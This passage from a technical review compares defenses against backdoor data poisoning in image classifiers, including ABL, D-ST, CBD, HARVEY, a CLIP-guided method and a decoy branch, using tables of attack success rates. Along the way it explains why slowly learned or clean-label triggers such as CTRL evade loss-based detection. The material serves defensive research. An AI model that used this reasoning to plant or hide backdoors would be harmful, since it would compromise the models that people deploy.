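D-ST, from 2022, looks for images whose features change unusually strongly when the defender transforms the images, for example by cropping or rotating them. A transformation can damage a trigger, which greatly changes the features if the network relied on that trigger. The defender sorts the data into clean, poisoned and suspicious sets, trains a feature extractor on all three with partial use of labels, and then trains a classifier.

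This signal should be strong for the label-consistent attack, because its images are hard to recognize once the trigger is damaged. It should be weaker for a regular wave over a bird, since cropping leaves part of the wave intact and the bird is easy to recognize without the wave.

CBD, from 2023, trains one model for only a few epochs, so that it learns the backdoor but little else. The defender then trains a second model whose features are pushed to be statistically independent of the first model's. The defender does not have to identify poisoned images, but the method depends on stopping the first model's training at the right time. If that model has already learned ordinary features, the second model has to avoid those too.

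### Results on label-consistent poison

*Two Sides of the Same Coin* compares these four defenses on label-consistent poison. Each cell gives the ASR followed by benign accuracy, in percent:

| Dataset and network | No defense | ABL | D-ST | CBD | HARVEY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN16-1 | 99.87 / 90.96 | 0.83 / 80.74 | 0.00 / 87.06 | 0.00 / 88.18 | 0.83 / 89.85 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 100.00 / 94.25 | 0.84 / 79.39 | 0.26 / 91.96 | 0.19 / 92.83 | 0.49 / 93.52 |
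| GTSRB, WRN16-1 | 100.00 / 97.41 | 5.44 / 95.39 | 0.90 / 85.86 | 19.13 / 88.81 | 0.02 / 96.78 |
| GTSRB, ResNet-18 | 100.00 / 97.22 | 0.01 / 92.56 | 2.15 / 78.06 | 0.00 / 75.58 | 0.00 / 96.30 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-34 | 99.99 / 57.43 | 0.01 / 49.93 | 0.01 / 57.89 | 0.84 / 50.01 | 0.00 / 57.37 |

All four defenses kept the ASR below 1% on CIFAR-10, where DBD had an ASR of 100% in the same series. The results on GTSRB are less uniform. With CBD, the ASR was 19.13% on the smaller network, and accuracy fell by more than 20 points on the larger one. Traffic signs are easier to learn than the objects in CIFAR-10, so CBD's first model probably learned ordinary features along with the trigger.

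ABL had a low ASR on CIFAR-10, but its benign accuracy with ResNet-18 fell by almost 15 points to 79.39%, its lowest for any of the six attacks on that network. Misclassifying every airplane, the target class, would lower accuracy by at most 10 points, so ABL must also have reduced accuracy on other classes. Xu and colleagues likewise tested ABL against 11 attacks and found its accuracy was lowest, at 82.1%, on the label-consistent attack. Unlearning correctly labeled images is a plausible cause, although neither comparison isolates it.

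The team that designed HARVEY ran the tests in the table, so an independent repetition would be valuable. However, the team gave ABL an advantage by trying six values of $\gamma$ and reporting the best defensive result, a choice that a real defender could not make without knowing the trigger.

On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, HARVEY found 99.92% of the label-consistent poison. About 39% of the images it discarded were clean, but benign accuracy fell by less than one point. HARVEY also kept the ASR below 1% on three other types of network. Changing the target class on CIFAR-10 made little difference to its results. This is an advantage over DBD's common cut, which seems to favor the attacker when the target class is easy to recognize.

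HARVEY's result on Tiny-ImageNet is less convincing. The attacker poisoned all 500 images of the target class, and HARVEY found 99% of them, leaving only about five images of that class for the final training. A network trained on so few examples of a class will hardly ever predict it, with or without a trigger. Losing one class in 200 can lower benign accuracy by at most half a percentage point, so the loss is hard to see in the table. D-ST's result on this dataset is puzzling because its sorting found only 4.6% of the poison, so something else in the method must have kept the ASR at 0.01%.

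The label-consistent attack is also the only clean-label attack in this comparison, and it is probably a favorable one for these defenses. Its perturbation makes each image hard to recognize, which strongly pushes the network to learn the trigger early.

### Triggers that the network learns slowly

An attack that leaves the bird recognizable gives the network less reason to learn the trigger quickly. The earlier model of the final layer, in which the trigger adds a weight $w$ to the target class's score, shows why this matters. A trigger with weight $w$ multiplies the odds of the target class, $p/(1-p)$, by $e^w$. Suppose that without the trigger the network gives a bird image a 60% probability of "bird" and a ship image a 1% probability of "bird":

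| Weight $w$ | Bird with the trigger, $p$ of "bird" | Loss with label "bird" | Ship with the trigger, $p$ of "bird" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 0.51 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 71% | 0.34 | 1.6% |
| 2 | 92% | 0.09 | 7% |
| 5 | 99.6% | 0.004 | 60% |

A clean bird that the network recognizes with 95% probability has a loss of 0.05. The poisoned bird looks more suspicious than the clean one only when $w$ exceeds about 2.5. If $w$ is 0.5 when the defender measures the losses, the poisoned bird looks like an ordinary image of medium difficulty. If $w$ then reaches 5 by the end of training, the finished network classifies the ship with the trigger as a bird.

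Measuring the losses later does not solve the problem, because by then the network has also fitted many clean images and their losses are close to zero too. ABL's failure against the checkerboard fits this explanation, since the checkerboard images did not have unusually low losses.

HARVEY's repeated rounds would not necessarily help, because they build on the first split. If the poisoned images have typical losses, about half of them end up among the first suspects, where the share of poison is no higher than in the whole dataset. The reference model could still learn the trigger in later rounds, but it would start without the higher share of poison that the method relies on.

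ABL also has trouble when the attacker poisons few images. On CIFAR-10 it isolates 500 images, so if the attacker alters only 20, at least 480 of the isolated images are clean, even if the network learns the trigger immediately. The unlearning step would then mostly teach the network to forget easy images.

### ABL against SIG and CTRL

*A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks* contains evidence that ABL's success depends on the clean-label attack. The paper, from 2025, improves existing attacks mainly by choosing better images to poison. Its method prefers target-class images that a benign model often forgets during training and that the model confuses with many different classes. The tests used CIFAR-10, with airplanes as the target class, and gave these ASRs in percent:

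| Trigger | Images to poison | No defense | ABL |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | random | 18.8 | 0 |
| BadNets | often forgotten | 52.9 | 8.4 |
| BadNets | improved choice | 56.2 | 14 |
| Blended | random | 57.6 | 15.1 |
| Blended | often forgotten | 76.1 | 9.2 |
| Blended | improved choice | 77.9 | 3.9 |
| SIG | original attack | 94.2 | 0.4 |
| SIG | improved attack | 97.2 | 0 |
| CTRL | original attack | 91.3 | 66.5 |
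| CTRL | improved attack | 96.5 | 85.8 |

ABL almost eliminated SIG but left CTRL with an ASR of 66.5%, and the improved attack raised this to 85.8%. Both attacks worked about equally well without a defense. A defender therefore cannot use a high ASR at the end of training to predict how easily ABL can remove the backdoor.

Choosing harder images has a mixed effect on ABL. Such images make the network more likely to learn the trigger early, which should help ABL find them. As expected, ABL became more effective against Blended as the attack became stronger, but it became less effective against BadNets and CTRL. Perhaps ABL isolated fewer poisoned images in those cases, or it isolated enough of them but the unlearning failed. Counting the triggered images among the isolated 1% would distinguish the two explanations.

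Xu and colleagues obtained a very different result for CTRL. In their test, ABL reduced CTRL's success rate from 95.9% to 2.4%, while their figure for SIG under ABL, 0.4%, matches the one above. They poisoned half of the airplane class and plotted the losses of the poisoned images, which became low early in training for SIG, CTRL and the label-consistent attack. In their setting the network evidently learned CTRL's pattern quickly. The speed may depend on the pattern's strength and on the number of poisoned images, because each poisoned image adds to the trigger's influence on training. ABL's threshold could also explain the difference, since a value that works against one attack may fail against another.

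### The CLIP-guided defense

The defense by Xu and colleagues looks for both wrong labels and fast-learned triggers. It flags the 10% of images whose labels fit worst according to CLIP and the 10% with the lowest loss after five epochs of ordinary training. Clean-label poison has correct labels, so only the early loss can expose it.

The defender then fine-tunes the trained model with three loss terms. The first trains it on images that look clean by both measures, the second makes it unlearn the labels of the suspect images, and the third pulls its predictions for those suspects toward CLIP's. Xu and colleagues measured these ASRs, in percent, on CIFAR-10. D-BR comes from the same 2022 paper as D-ST.

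| Attack | No defense | ABL | D-BR | CLIP-guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTRL | 95.9 | 2.4 | 98.3 | 0.1 |
| SIG | 93.9 | 0.4 | 49.6 | 0.0 |
| Label-consistent | 98.4 | 5.2 | 1.7 | 0.0 |

The CLIP-guided defense also kept benign accuracy at 93.2% or higher for all three attacks. D-BR stopped only the label-consistent attack, as one would expect if it responds to images that become hard to recognize when a transformation damages the trigger.

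CLIP helps a great deal in removing clean-label backdoors, though not in finding them. When Xu and colleagues left out the term based on CLIP's predictions and kept the other two, the average ASR of the clean-label attacks was still 93.8%. In their setting, removing the backdoor therefore required both finding the poison and giving the network correct answers for the images it was unlearning.

CTRL was harder to remove on some other datasets. Across 17 datasets, the ASR was at most 0.7% on 12 and between 5.5% and 9.7% on the other five, which included CIFAR-100 and a set of food photographs. Some low values may partly reflect a weak attack, since in a separate test on CIFAR-100 the clean-label attacks had an average ASR of only 38.3% without a defense.

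### A decoy branch for the trigger

Zhu and colleagues use a removable side branch instead of sorting the images. The branch runs directly from the input to the classifier, parallel to the main network. For WRN16-1, it has only two convolutional layers. It can learn a simple trigger quickly but not the varied appearance of birds.

During training, the model's prediction is a weighted average of the branch's and the main network's predictions, with more weight on whichever is less certain for each image. If the branch has already learned an easy, clean image of a bird, the main network gets a high weight and can learn it too. This weighting would also let the main network learn the trigger, so additional loss terms force the two parts to use different features and make different predictions.

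On CIFAR-10 with WRN16-1, the defense reduced SIG's attack success rate (ASR) from 70.50% to 0.00%, with a benign accuracy of 89.42%. Zhu and colleagues also tested the label-consistent attack, Narcissus, and the 2025 clean-label attack PCBA, and report ASRs below or near 1% across their experiments.

The defense's success against SIG depended on which loss terms it used. With the branch but none of the additional terms, the ASR was 76.80%. Adding the two terms that separate features and predictions was enough to reduce it to zero. A third term, which pushes each part away from what the other learned in the previous epoch, raised the ASR to 80.94%. It returned to zero only with a fourth term, which encourages the branch to keep what it has already learned. Zhu and colleagues explain that in a clean-label attack the trigger competes with the real features of the target class, so the branch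 can easily lose what it has learned about the trigger.

The branch does little harm when there is no poison, because it does not require the defender to treat a fixed share of the images as poisoned. On clean CIFAR-10 data, Zhu and colleagues measured 90.37% accuracy with the branch, 91.19% with ordinary training, and 70.35% with ABL.
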